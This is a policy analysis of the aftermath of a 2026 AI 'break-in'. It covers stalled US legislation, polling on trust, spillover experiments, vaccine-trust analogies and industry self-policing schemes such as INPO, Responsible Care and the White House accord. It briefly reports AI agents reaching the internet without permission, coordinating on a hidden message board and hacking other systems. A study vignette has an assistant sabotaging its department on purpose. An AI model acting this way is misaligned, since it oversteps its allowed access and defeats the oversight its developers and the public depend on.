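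Some AI safety advocates were "viscerally angry" about the draft of Anthropic's leaked AI safety bill because they thought it would make a dangerous model harder to stop. Anthropic promised to revise it, Stanciuc (2026) reported on 20 October in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*.

A few days later, the news site Punchbowl reported that Thune, Cruz and Klobuchar had been close to proposing a bill when disagreements with Anthropic held it up. According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, Anthropic wanted companies to disclose their models' risks publicly and did not want the Commerce Department to have a continuing power to seek orders against them. The dispute can't fully explain the stall, because the talks had reached a standstill weeks before anyone reported it, but it may have prolonged the standstill.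 Anthropic was not opposing all regulation, since it wanted a stricter rule on disclosure as well as a weaker one on enforcement.

### Whether the moment has passed

By mid-September, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* (Everett and Gold, 2026) called the window for passing AI safety legislation before the elections "essentially shut". Senator Kennedy told Everett and Gold that passing an AI bill would be impossible before the elections and probably also in the "lame duck" session between the elections and January. By 28 September, the only AI measure with a plausible chance of passing before the elections was a weak one on electricity costs, according to *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (News From The States, 2026).

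Newsquawk argued that when Congress postpones a technology bill to its next session, the effort usually fades. Bills that have not passed also expire when a new Congress begins in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Thomas Massie, a departing Republican congressman from Kentucky, said that technology executives write the laws that govern them and fund the politicians who vote on them, and that Congress would never "bite the hand that feeds it".

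Others in Congress were still preparing for 2027. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reported that on 7 October, Cantwell published a framework for dealing with catastrophic AI risks and a House Democrat released a draft bill to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The November elections gave Democrats a majority in both chambers from January. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) describes a new House group on AI safety, led by two Democrats and Moran, the Republican behind the July kill-switch bill. Elissa Slotkin, a Democratic senator from Michigan, proposed a joint committee of both chambers, modelled on the one Congress created in 1946 to oversee nuclear technology.

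The history of drug law also suggests that 5 December, 137 days after OpenAI's disclosure, was too soon to judge. The 1962 drug law took 87 days, but the 1938 and 2007 laws took longer than 137. Supporters of AI laws have no fixed deadline like the 2007 renewal of the FDA's fees, so they would need to find another bill that Congress has to pass.

The new majority can schedule votes that Thune and Johnson did not. It will still need Republican support to reach 60 votes in the Senate, and then either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in each chamber to override his veto.

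## How far public trust falls, and whether it falls on every company

Congress passed no AI safety law in the months after the July 2026 break-in, although polls showed most Americans wanted AI companies to meet safety standards. One reason may be that the break-in changed few people's minds. Many Americans already distrusted the industry, and a failure that confirms what voters think probably puts less new pressure on politicians than one that surprises voters.

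A trust shock is a measurable fall in public trust that follows one event. To measure it, researchers need answers to the same question from before and after the event, because a change in wording can change the answers. Ideally, they also have a comparison group, since trust may be falling for other reasons.

Suppose trust in a company falls from 60 to 45 percent after a failure, while trust in a similar company falls from 60 to 55 percent. Subtracting one fall from the other gives a shock of 10 points:

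(60 − 45) − (60 − 55) = 10

This assumes that the second company lost trust for unrelated reasons. If people trusted it less because of the first company's failure, those 5 points are spillover, and the shock to the first company was really 15. To measure spillover, researchers need to compare people who heard about the failure with people who did not, which is easiest in an experiment.

### Experiments on judging all AIs by one

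*The AI Double Standard* (Manoli, Pauketat and Anthis, 2025) asked 720 Americans to read a short story about an office assistant, who was a chatbot for some participants and a person for others. In one version, the assistant disrupted the whole department by deliberately downloading malicious software to have an excuse for falling behind. In the other, the assistant downloaded ordinary software and nothing went wrong. Participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how likely the assistant was to do bad things such as breaking the law. They also rated chatbot assistants or human assistants in general.

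A second study, with 684 people, kept the story but named the assistant Ezal. Instead of rating assistants, every participant rated both "AIs, in general" and "humans, in general". The table shows how badly people who had read about one member of a group expected that group to behave.

| Group rated | After ordinary behaviour | After misconduct | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1: chatbot assistants | 2.74 | 3.93 | 1.19 |
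| Study 1: human assistants | 2.67 | 3.49 | 0.82 |
| Study 2: AIs in general | 2.51 | 3.61 | 1.10 |
| Study 2: humans in general | 4.05 | 4.15 | 0.10 |

In the first study, one assistant's misconduct damaged the reputation of its whole group, whether the assistant was a chatbot or a person. The damage was somewhat larger for chatbots, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the second study, the damage spread to AIs in general but not to humans in general. When the assistant, Ezal, was an AI, its own negative rating rose by 2.79 points, and nearly 40 percent of that rise carried over to AIs in general. When Ezal was human, about 3 percent carried over to humans in general.

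Manoli and colleagues suggest that people see humans as varied and AIs as much alike. They did not test this explanation, and because they made three changes at once, nobody can tell which one protected humans' reputation. The "double standard" in the title also needs a qualification, because AIs started with a better reputation than humans. Even after reading about a badly behaved AI, participants expected less misconduct from AIs in general (3.61) than other participants expected from humans in general after reading about a badly behaved person (4.15).

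Participants gave their ratings right after reading a single invented story, so the ratings don't measure how long the damage would last. Manoli and colleagues also excluded about 18 percent of the people they recruited, mostly for being wrong about whether the assistant was human or AI. The public includes inattentive readers like these, and a news story might affect them differently.

*Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) examined mistakes rather than deliberate misconduct. It reports 13 studies of AI in government services, with 3,724 participants in total. In the first study, 205 people read a news article about a disabled woman in Arkansas whose home care had dropped from 56 hours a week to 32. Some read that an algorithm had made the decision, and others that a person had. They then rated how likely an algorithm, or a person, doing the same work in Kentucky was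 to miscalculate.

The average rating was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. This difference is modest, about a third of a standard deviation (d = 0.36). If you picked one reader from each group at random, the one who had read about the algorithm would give the higher rating about 60 percent of the time. The effect was almost the same in a sample of 300 people chosen to match the US population (d = 0.35) and among 202 people with a background in technology (d = 0.34).

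Another study found a larger effect, 0.55, among 502 people. Participants also judged how similar the algorithms, or the people, doing this kind of work were to one another. They thought the algorithms were much more alike, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the difference in their predictions. People who did well on a 16-question test of AI knowledge generalised from one algorithm to another as readily as people who did badly.

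Everyone in these comparisons read about a failure before making a prediction, so the difference may only reflect an existing belief that algorithms make more mistakes than people. A further study, with 403 participants, makes this less likely. When Longoni and colleagues told participants that the algorithms, or the workers, had little in common with one another, the difference disappeared. If participants had a general dislike of algorithms, it should have remained.

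The two sets of experiments seem to conflict: Longoni and colleagues found more spillover for AI than for people in the same job, while the first study by Manoli and colleagues found no clear difference. Manoli and colleagues argue that people see human assistants as a narrow, uniform group, but the benefits workers in Longoni and colleagues' experiments were an equally narrow group. A simpler possibility is that the first study was too small to confirm a difference. Its results pointed the same way, with a rise of 1.19 for chatbots and 0.82 for people.

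The experiments suggest that an AI company can limit the damage from a rival's failure by convincing people that its own models are different. That was hard to do in 2026, when Anthropic, Meta and Google had all had break-ins of their own. Longoni and colleagues point out that government algorithms come from many different suppliers, so a failure in one state is little evidence about the algorithms in another. Leading AI models have more in common, so it may have been reasonable for people to judge them all by OpenAI's agents.

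### A scare that spread to every vaccine

Vaccines offer better evidence from real events, because researchers were already asking the public about them when something went wrong.

Dengvaxia is a vaccine against dengue, a viral infection spread by mosquitoes. The Philippines licensed it in December 2015 and soon began giving it to schoolchildren. In November 2017 its maker, Sanofi Pasteur, announced that the vaccine could raise the risk of severe dengue in people who had never been infected. The Philippines suspended the programme. By then more than 830,000 children had received at least one dose, according to *Estimating the proportion of vaccine-induced hospitalized dengue cases among Dengvaxia vaccinees*.

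The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine (LSHTM) led a survey of 1,500 Filipinos in 2018 and compared it with data from 2015. LSHTM's *Dramatic drop in public confidence after Philippines dengue vaccine controversy* reports how many people strongly agreed with three statements:

| Statement | 2015 | 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Vaccines are important | 93% | 32% |
| Vaccines are safe | 82% | 21% |
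| Vaccines are effective | 82% | 22% |

The statements were about vaccines in general, so the fault in one product had damaged confidence in all of them. Parents acted on their doubts, and *Medical knowledge, political tension, and social relevance*, a study of Philippine television coverage, describes a steep fall in general vaccination rates, which helped measles and polio spread.

The figures exaggerate the change because they count only people who strongly agreed. A parent who went from "strongly agree" to milder agreement adds as much to the fall as one who turned against vaccines completely. The surveys also had no comparison group and were more than two years apart.

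Some of the lost confidence came back. Between the 2015 and 2018 surveys, the share of Filipinos who strongly agreed that vaccines were safe fell by 61 points. *Mapping global trends in vaccine confidence and investigating barriers to vaccine uptake* (de Figueiredo, Simas and colleagues, 2020) combined 290 surveys, including six from the Philippines, across 149 countries. It estimated that by December 2019 the share was 23 points lower than in November 2015, with a plausible range of 6 to 40 points. Because this estimate is uncertain and comes from a statistical model instead of a single survey, the difference between 61 and 23 is only a rough guide to the recovery. The Philippines was among the ten most confident countries in 2015 but ranked no higher than 70th in 2019.

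Other countries responded to the same Sanofi announcement by changing their guidelines and labels, but in the Philippines it set off a political fight. Heidi Larson, who led the LSHTM study, said the announcement worsened existing political tensions. The different responses suggest that the vaccine's fault alone does not explain the collapse in trust. However, Philippine parents had more to be angry about than people in countries that had barely used Dengvaxia, because their children had already been vaccinated.

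### A pause that hurt one brand

On 13 April 2021, the FDA and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency, recommended a pause in the use of Johnson & Johnson's COVID-19 vaccine. They had six reports of a rare blood clot in the brain among people recently given the vaccine, according to *Response of Unvaccinated US Adults to Official Information About the Pause*. The agencies lifted the pause on 23 April after reviewing the evidence.

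A YouGov poll was already under way when the U.S. announced its pause on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine. *Did U.S. pause on Johnson & Johnson vaccine help or harm vaccine confidence* (Jacobson, 2021) reports that 52 percent of people who answered before the announcement considered that vaccine safe, compared with 37 percent of those who answered afterwards. The figure for the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines stayed at nearly 60 percent, so almost all of the loss of trust fell on the company with the problem. This is close to an ideal measurement of a trust shock, because people answered the same question only days apart and there were two rival products for comparison.

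SurveyMonkey's *Poll*, which drew on more than 40,000 responses a week, found an even larger effect on people's intentions. Among unvaccinated adults who wanted a vaccine, the share willing to take Johnson & Johnson's fell from 47 percent on the day before the announcement to 19 percent about a week later. Willingness to take the other two vaccines held steady or rose slightly. Willingness to take Johnson & Johnson's fell among men and older people too, although women under 50 faced the greatest risk of clots.

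Most studies found that the pause did not make the public more reluctant to get any COVID-19 vaccine. *Effect of the suspension of the J&J COVID-19 vaccine on vaccine hesitancy* (Hsieh, Rak and colleagues, 2022) used a US Census Bureau survey that ran every two weeks from January to April 2021. The trend in the share of hesitant adults did not change significantly, although people who were already hesitant became more worried about safety and effectiveness. The COVID States Project's *Update on the Johnson & Johnson vaccine pause* also found no evidence that the pause affected people's intentions to get vaccinated.

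Some results, however, suggest that one company's failure can reduce trust in its competitors. *COVID-19 vaccination preferences during a pause in Johnson & Johnson vaccine administration* surveyed 915 people, of whom 37 percent were unvaccinated. Among the unvaccinated, 61 percent of those who had heard about the blood clots that prompted the pause wanted no vaccine at all, compared with 41 percent of those who had not. Distrust of the Johnson & Johnson vaccine may have spread to the other vaccines, but people who already opposed vaccines may also have paid more attention to bad news about them.

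*Impact of vaccine pause due to Thrombosis with thrombocytopenia syndrome (TTS)* (Salmon, Schuh and colleagues, 2022) reports answers from 56,193 unvaccinated Americans surveyed before, during and after the pause. The share who were hesitant rose by 0.7 percentage points a day before the pause and 0.4 points a day during it, then levelled off. This share could have risen without anyone changing their mind, because willing people left the group when they got vaccinated. For example, if 60 of 100 unvaccinated people are hesitant and 20 of the willing ones get vaccinated, the hesitant share rises from 60 to 75 percent. The same problem affects a Kaiser Family Foundation poll that Jacobson cites. Worry about serious side effects rose from 70 to 81 percent among people not yet convinced they should get vaccinated right away, but the less worried may have been leaving that group.

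When Salmon and colleagues told unvaccinated people about the pause and asked how it affected them, 48 percent said it made them less willing to take the Johnson & Johnson vaccine, and 43 percent said it made them less willing to take Pfizer's or Moderna's. These figures may overstate the spillover, because the question prompted people to report an effect, and someone who had never intended to get vaccinated could easily answer "less willing". The polls that tracked opinion of each vaccine before and after the announcement are better evidence, and they show little spillover.

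Brand names may have helped limit the damage to public trust. Americans could choose vaccines by name, and two of them used a different technology, mRNA. Similarly, after some drug withdrawals, patients switched to products that did not seem to have the same fault.

### Whether an open pause protects trust

The pause seems to have reassured many people that someone was checking for problems. In an Axios/Ipsos poll that Jacobson cites, 91 percent had heard of the pause, and 88 percent of those called it a responsible decision. In the survey by Salmon and colleagues, 34 percent said that learning about the pause increased their trust in vaccine safety monitoring, and 40 percent said it made no difference.

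The reaction depended heavily on whether people trusted the agency behind the decision:

| Effect of the pause | People who trusted the CDC | People who did not |
|---|---|---|
| More trust in safety monitoring | 46.6% | 19.1% |
| Less trust in safety monitoring | 13.3% | 51.6% |
| Less willing to take a different COVID-19 vaccine | 22.4% | 63.8% |

None of this shows what would have happened without a pause, because the news about blood clots might have done as much damage by itself. In March 2021, some European countries paused the Oxford-AstraZeneca vaccine and others did not. *The impact of pausing the Oxford-AstraZeneca COVID-19 vaccine on uptake in Europe* compared the two groups and found no significant difference in later vaccination, either with that vaccine or with all COVID-19 vaccines together. Over time, all the countries used relatively little of the AstraZeneca vaccine.

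News of a pause in one country may have worried people in another, in which case the comparison would miss some of the harm. Vaccination rates also depend on supply and government policy as well as trust. Still, the evidence gives regulators little reason to avoid a pause for fear of frightening the public.

The vaccine evidence is less encouraging for AI companies that announce their own pauses, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in August 2026. A public agency paused the vaccine, and the pause mostly reassured people who already trusted that agency. Fewer people already trust AI companies. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 30 September, found that only 24 percent of Americans had some or a lot of trust in the leaders of AI companies, while 29 percent had not much and 45 percent had none.

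### American opinion of AI before and after the break-in

The same Quinnipiac poll provides the most useful measurement of how the break-in affected opinion. It asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives, and 53 percent said more harm while 34 percent said more good. Quinnipiac described these results as "little changed" from its poll of 30 March, nearly four months before OpenAI disclosed the break-in. By late September, Americans had also had time to hear about Anthropic's break-ins and the industry's own calls for a slowdown.

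A shock as large as the one that hit the Johnson & Johnson vaccine would almost certainly have shown up. A small one might not. AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), a poll of 2,140 adults, has a margin of error of 2.9 percentage points. The margin for the difference between two polls of that kind is larger:

√(2.9² + 2.9²) ≈ 4.1 points

A pair of such polls could therefore miss a 3-point fall. Two polls six months apart would also miss a fall in July that had reversed by September.

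The question's wording also matters, because the break-in raised doubts about whether companies can control their AI agents, and a person could take those doubts seriously without expecting any effect on daily life. A question about loss of control, asked in the same words before and after July, might have shown a larger change. In September, Quinnipiac found that 73 percent of respondents were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival, but a single poll can't show whether the summer's events had made people more worried.

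Readers can also mistake survey results for a reaction to news that broke after the survey. Tangermann (2026), in *The AI Industry Has Fumbled Its Public Image So Badly*, reported on 21 August that 52 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, up from 37 percent in 2021. The break-in had been in the news for a month by then, but the Pew Research Center had surveyed its 3,488 respondents in June. Opinion had therefore soured over five years without a single dramatic cause.

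Concern about jobs probably explains more of that trend than fear of rogue agents. In the Pew survey, 71 percent expected AI to reduce jobs in the United States over the next two decades, and only 5 percent expected it to create more. The break-in gave these people no new information about their main worry, which may be one reason opinion stayed so stable.

These polls can't show whether the public blamed OpenAI more than its rivals, because their questions were about AI in general or the leaders of AI companies as a group. To find out, a pollster would have had to ask about OpenAI, Anthropic and Google by name shortly before 21 July and again in the nine days before Anthropic disclosed its own break-ins.

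### Why a hostile public has had little political effect

Support for regulation was broad in September 2026. In a Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent of Americans wanted AI companies to be required to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, and 9 percent were opposed. Given four options for the pace of AI development, 30 percent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. An AP-NORC poll conducted on 24–28 September found that 64 percent thought AI was developing too fast, including 54 percent of Republicans and 76 percent of Democrats.

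These questions measure how many people hold an opinion, not how many would vote because of it. A person can support safety standards but choose a candidate based on prices or immigration, so a politician can ignore that person's view on AI without losing their vote.

Neither party had much to gain from the issue. AP-NORC found that 23 percent trusted the Democrats more to handle AI, 21 percent trusted the Republicans more, and 39 percent trusted neither. Suppose one voter in ten chose whichever party they trusted more on AI, and these voters had the same opinions as everyone else. The Democrats would get 2.3 percent of all votes from them and the Republicans 2.1 percent, a difference of 0.2 points that could decide only a very close election.

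President Trump's ratings were worse than his party's. Ortutay and Sanders (2026) report in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* that 67 percent disapproved of how he was handling AI. That disapproval did not automatically help the Democrats. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the reporters that his opposition to regulation frustrated her, but she doubted that the Democrats would do better. Only about half of the people who identified with a party thought their own side was better equipped to deal with AI.

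People who dislike AI also want different things from the government. About eight in ten told AP-NORC that keeping AI under human control should be a high priority, about as many wanted to protect workers, and most wanted to limit environmental harm. A law on safety testing would not help a truck driver who expects to lose work to self-driving vehicles. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent worried more about people using AI to do harm, and 33 percent worried more about AI agents acting on their own. Several of the bills that stalled in Congress dealt mainly with the smaller group's concern about rogue agents.

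The polls weaken one argument against those bills, the need to compete with China. Slightly fewer than half of Americans told AP-NORC that competing with China should be a high priority in AI policy. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say so, which may help explain why the argument was more persuasive in Congress than among the public.

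## How industries police themselves after a shared scandal

Most pollsters asked Americans about AI in general, and people often judge an industry as a whole. When outsiders can't tell careful companies from careless ones, the companies share a reputation, and the worst can ruin it for the rest. Every company then has reason to want its rivals policed, but also to let others pay for the policing.

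Suppose five companies share a reputation, and a scandal at any one of them would cost each of the five $400 million. For $10 million a year, a company can cut its own yearly chance of causing a scandal by one percentage point. That saves the company only $4 million a year on average, so it won't pay, even though the five companies together would save $20 million. If all five paid, each would spend $10 million and save $20 million, gaining $10 million. But a company that refused while the other four paid would gain $16 million without spending anything. A yearly penalty of more than $6 million for refusing would make paying the better choice.

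Somebody has to catch and penalise companies that refuse to comply, and that work also costs money and makes enemies. American nuclear operators and chemical companies each tried to organise this kind of enforcement after a disaster.

### Nuclear operators after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. The operators misread the situation and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half of the reactor core melted. Eighteen months earlier, the same kind of valve had stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, where operators made the same mistake while the reactor was running at low power. An engineer at the company that built both reactors had warned colleagues about it, but the warning never reached the operators at Three Mile Island.

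After the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island, a presidential commission told the nuclear industry to set and police its own standards. By the end of the year the operators had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), and every American utility with a nuclear plant joined. *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), the political scientist Joseph Rees's book about INPO, takes its title from the operators' belief that another bad accident at any plant could end nuclear power in the whole country. Federal law also required all the operators to contribute if an accident did more damage than the plant's own insurance covered.

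INPO sends a team to each plant roughly every two years. The team includes staff on loan from other utilities, who know where to look for problems and take home what they learn. The team spends about two weeks watching operators, checking maintenance and training, and interviewing managers. INPO then grades the plant from 1 (the best) to 5.

In Rees's account, good advice was not enough to change the weakest companies. INPO got further in the 1980s by presenting the grades at a closed annual meeting of the utilities' chief executives. An executive with a badly run plant had to sit among peers who knew about it and whose own plants it endangered. INPO kept the grades from the public, so operators had less reason to fear showing inspectors their problems.

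A bad grade could also cost a utility money. After the accident, the utilities set up a jointly owned mutual insurer that requires them to belong to INPO and considers their grades when it sets premiums.

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal regulator, could close a plant, which INPO could not. INPO had criticised the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the NRC ordered it to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO's president then sent the owner, Philadelphia Electric, a scathing letter blaming its management, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peach Bottom stayed shut for about two years. Pressure from other executives evidently worked better once the NRC had shown what could happen to a company that ignored that pressure.

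Plants became more reliable in this period, with the average American reactor going from about seven unplanned automatic shutdowns in 1980 to about one a year by the early 1990s. INPO's contribution is hard to measure because every operator joined, leaving no comparison group, and the NRC tightened its own rules at the same time. Inspectors from both INPO and the NRC also missed damage at Davis-Besse, where workers found in 2002 that acid had eaten almost all the way through the reactor's steel lid.

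### Chemical companies after Bhopal

On the night of 2 December 1984, a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, leaked poisonous gas that killed thousands of people. The plant belonged to a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. Canada's chemical trade association started a safety programme called Responsible Care the next year, and its American counterpart, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted it in 1988.

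American members had to commit to principles and follow codes on matters such as pollution, accident prevention and emergency planning. But each company assessed its own progress. The association did not inspect plants, and in the programme's first decade it expelled no member for falling short.

Andrew King and Michael Lenox, two management researchers, tested the Responsible Care programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). They used the Toxics Release Inventory, which Congress created in 1986, partly because of Bhopal. American factories must report to this public register how much of each listed chemical they release. King and Lenox weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each plant's releases with those of similar-sized plants in the same line of business. Their data covered thousands of plants from 1987 to 1996, including many whose owners had not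 joined the programme.

The whole industry got cleaner, but members improved no faster than non-members, and perhaps more slowly. The companies that joined also tended to be dirtier than similar companies. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to maintain without explicit penalties, because a company can benefit from the reputation that comes with membership without paying to clean up.

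Companies chose whether to join, which complicates the comparison. If members' plants were harder to clean up, the programme could have helped them and still left them behind non-members. The economists Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger tried to allow for this in a 2013 study of the years 1988 to 2001. They estimated that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted air pollution by about 16 percent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

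In a separate study, however, the same two economists found that membership in Responsible Care, which began as a response to an accident, cut accidents by roughly two-thirds. One possible explanation is that a company pays for much of an accident itself, through damaged equipment, injured workers and lawsuits, so it has its own reasons to follow good advice. Routine pollution mostly harms other people, so a company needs more outside pressure to cut it.

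Responsible Care may also have protected reputations better than it reduced pollution. Michael Barnett and King found in 2008 that an accident at one chemical company lowered the share prices of others, and that this effect shrank after the industry set up the programme. If investors believed that members had become cleaner, they overestimated the improvement. The American association later required members to have outside auditors certify their management systems, which at least made it harder to join in name only.

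### Why the nuclear programme was stronger

INPO's inspectors could see what a plant was doing, and a company that performed badly lost standing, money and possibly its permission to operate. Responsible Care relied on companies' reports about themselves, and its strongest penalty, expulsion, would have cost the association a member's fees and left the polluter in business.

Nuclear operators had other advantages that other industries can't easily copy. There were only a few dozen operators, and they all ran similar reactors. In the 1980s most sold electricity in their own regions at regulated prices, so a utility in Georgia lost no customers by helping one in Ohio. There were far more chemical companies, and they made many different products and competed with one another.

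Like nuclear power, frontier AI has few companies, and they use similar technology. In the experiments on spillover, people readily judged one AI by another's misconduct. But the leading AI companies compete intensely for the same customers, and an engineer on loan to a rival's laboratory could learn things worth billions of dollars.

### What the Frontier Model Forum shares

The AI industry had a safety group before the July 2026 break-in. Leading developers founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and in March 2025 its members signed a voluntary agreement to share information about the dangers of frontier AI. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), published two months before the break-in, lists six participating companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI.

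The agreement covers flaws in models, including ways around their safeguards; threats from people trying to steal or manipulate a model; and dangerous abilities, such as hacking or acting autonomously. Members may use the information they receive only for listed safety and security purposes, such as testing models or planning for incidents.

Outsiders can't easily judge the results. In November 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, found the agreement's practical details unclear. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities* reports that members have exchanged security flaws and collections of "jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. It says the exchange helped members improve their security but doesn't describe a particular improvement.

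The Forum considers this kind of voluntary exchange better suited to near misses than formal reports to a government are. In May, OpenAI discovered a near miss in which an agent had reached the internet without permission. But Anthropic began reviewing its own past tests only in July, after reading OpenAI's public announcement, which suggests that any earlier warning through the Forum was not enough to prompt a review. Before the Three Mile Island accident, one company's lesson likewise did not reach another in time.

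The Forum only exchanges information and does not inspect or grade its members. The Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software, and its partners in an industry alliance have proposed an incident exchange called SAFE with firmer expectations. According to Channel Dive, members would have four business days to report an incident to the exchange and 30 days to publish a preliminary account, subject to security and legal limits. They would also tell customers about a credible exposure of the customers' data within a set time, such as 72 hours.

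### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with executives of six companies: Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Amazon and Microsoft, both Forum members, did not sign.

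Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes the four layers of checks that the two-page document asks of each company:

- Controls that monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, in training and after release. The company should also make sure its models do not hack into other systems.
- An internal team that confirms the controls work and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
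- An independent outside auditor or evaluator that assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these people and sees that the company acts on them.

The accord's line about hacking addresses what OpenAI's and Anthropic's models had done that summer. But some of its promises cover measures the companies were already taking or had already promised, according to *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026).

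The accord is voluntary and creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump planned to appoint someone to oversee it, along with a committee of about 10 people to "watch over the whole enterprise". The Super Intelligence Force he announced five days later might take on some of that work. Its members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*).

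Under the accord's four layers, each AI company's auditors report to its own board. That differs from what Trump told reporters: "They're going to be policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). INPO comes closer to that description, because it shows each nuclear operator's grades to the chief executives of all the others. The AI companies' joint commitment is to meet regularly and work out standards and best practices.

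Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, told Rugaber and colleagues that he was wary of putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the summer's hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the danger. The accord itself allows for regulation, stating that over time "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws and regulations."

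### A standards body without a regulator

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had a more ambitious plan to create a standards body. They had been discussing it before Amodei publicly called for joint testing and auditing in September, according to The Information's *Inside the AI Industry’s Behind-the-Scenes Push to Police Itself*. On 15 September, OpenAI confirmed the work, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026).

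Google, OpenAI and Anthropic planned a body provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hoped to launch by early 2027. It would reportedly set standards for testing models before release and for reporting incidents, and certify outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies had not said how it would enforce its rules.

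The AI companies took the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American stockbrokers, as their model. But their arrangement lacks FINRA's legal powers and government supervision. Most brokers who deal with the public must belong to FINRA by law, it can fine them or ban them from the business, and a federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission, supervises it. The AI companies had wanted federal oversight at first, but a draft executive order to provide it did not win enough support inside the Trump administration.

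Without a legal duty to join, a company can stay out. Zuckerberg reportedly advised Trump against the idea, according to *Top AI companies have discussed creating their own standards body* (Gold, 2026). If Meta did not join, it could avoid the cost of the standards and still benefit if they made the public trust AI more, like the company in the example that gains $16 million without paying anything.

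| Programme | Who takes part | Who checks | Penalty for falling short |
|---|---|---|---|
| INPO | Every US nuclear operator | Visiting teams, with staff from other plants | Pressure from peers and higher premiums; the NRC can close a plant |
| Responsible Care, first decade | Members of the trade association | Each company itself | Expulsion, never used |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement | Six AI companies | Nobody; members exchange information | None announced |
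| White House accord | Six AI companies | Internal teams and an outside auditor | None in law |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI (planned) | Google, OpenAI and Anthropic | Outside auditors it certifies | Not announced |

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic

A careful company can also try to escape its industry's shared reputation by showing outsiders how it differs from its rivals. In September Amodei proposed that AI companies give teams of outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access" to verify whether the companies were following their own safety practices. Anthropic promised to do this immediately, without waiting for others, according to *Slowing AI Development Backed by OpenAI After 2026 Breach* (Mills, 2026).

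Having evaluators at a company all year would be a large change from METR's short visit to OpenAI after the break-in. They could read internal messages and talk to the staff who first notice something odd, such as the on-call staff at OpenAI who knew about the agents' message board in June.

The NRC similarly keeps full-time inspectors at each nuclear plant, but a utility can't choose them or send them away, and they report to an agency that can shut the plant. Anthropic made its offer voluntarily and could withdraw it. Evaluators who depend on the company for access may also hesitate to criticise it.

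Mills thinks business customers can verify this arrangement more easily than OpenAI's calls for national standards. Whether they can depends on what the evaluators are allowed to publish. If the evaluators can report bad news without Anthropic's approval, their silence is reassuring, and rivals that refuse similar visits will start to look as if they are hiding something. If Anthropic can edit the findings, customers learn little more than they would from its own statements.

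### The antitrust objection

Competitors who agree on how they will behave can easily break the law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and companies have sometimes used safety as an excuse for them. In 1969 the US government sued the big American carmakers, alleging that they had used a joint research programme to delay pollution controls by agreeing that none would install a device before the others. The companies settled without admitting wrongdoing.

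Safety standards can also keep out competitors. In the 1980s, makers of steel electrical conduit, the pipe that protects wiring, paid for people to join a fire safety association and vote down a proposal to approve plastic conduit. The Supreme Court ruled in 1988 that the plastic manufacturer could sue. A frontier AI standard written by Google, OpenAI and Anthropic could similarly require tests that only rich companies can afford, or set rules that no open-weight model can meet. AI industry groups already divide along these lines. The technology journalist Cawley (2026) reported in *Nvidia launches Open Secure AI Alliance* that Nvidia's alliance for open security tools started without the three companies.

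Companies also can't assume that a good cause protects them from antitrust law. A professional society of engineers argued that its members should refuse to bid on price because competitive bidding would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court rejected the argument in 1978, holding that competitors can't excuse an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. The president's signature on the White House accord doesn't settle whether the accord is legal either. In a 1940 case against oil companies, the Court held that informal approval from government officials was no defence to price fixing.

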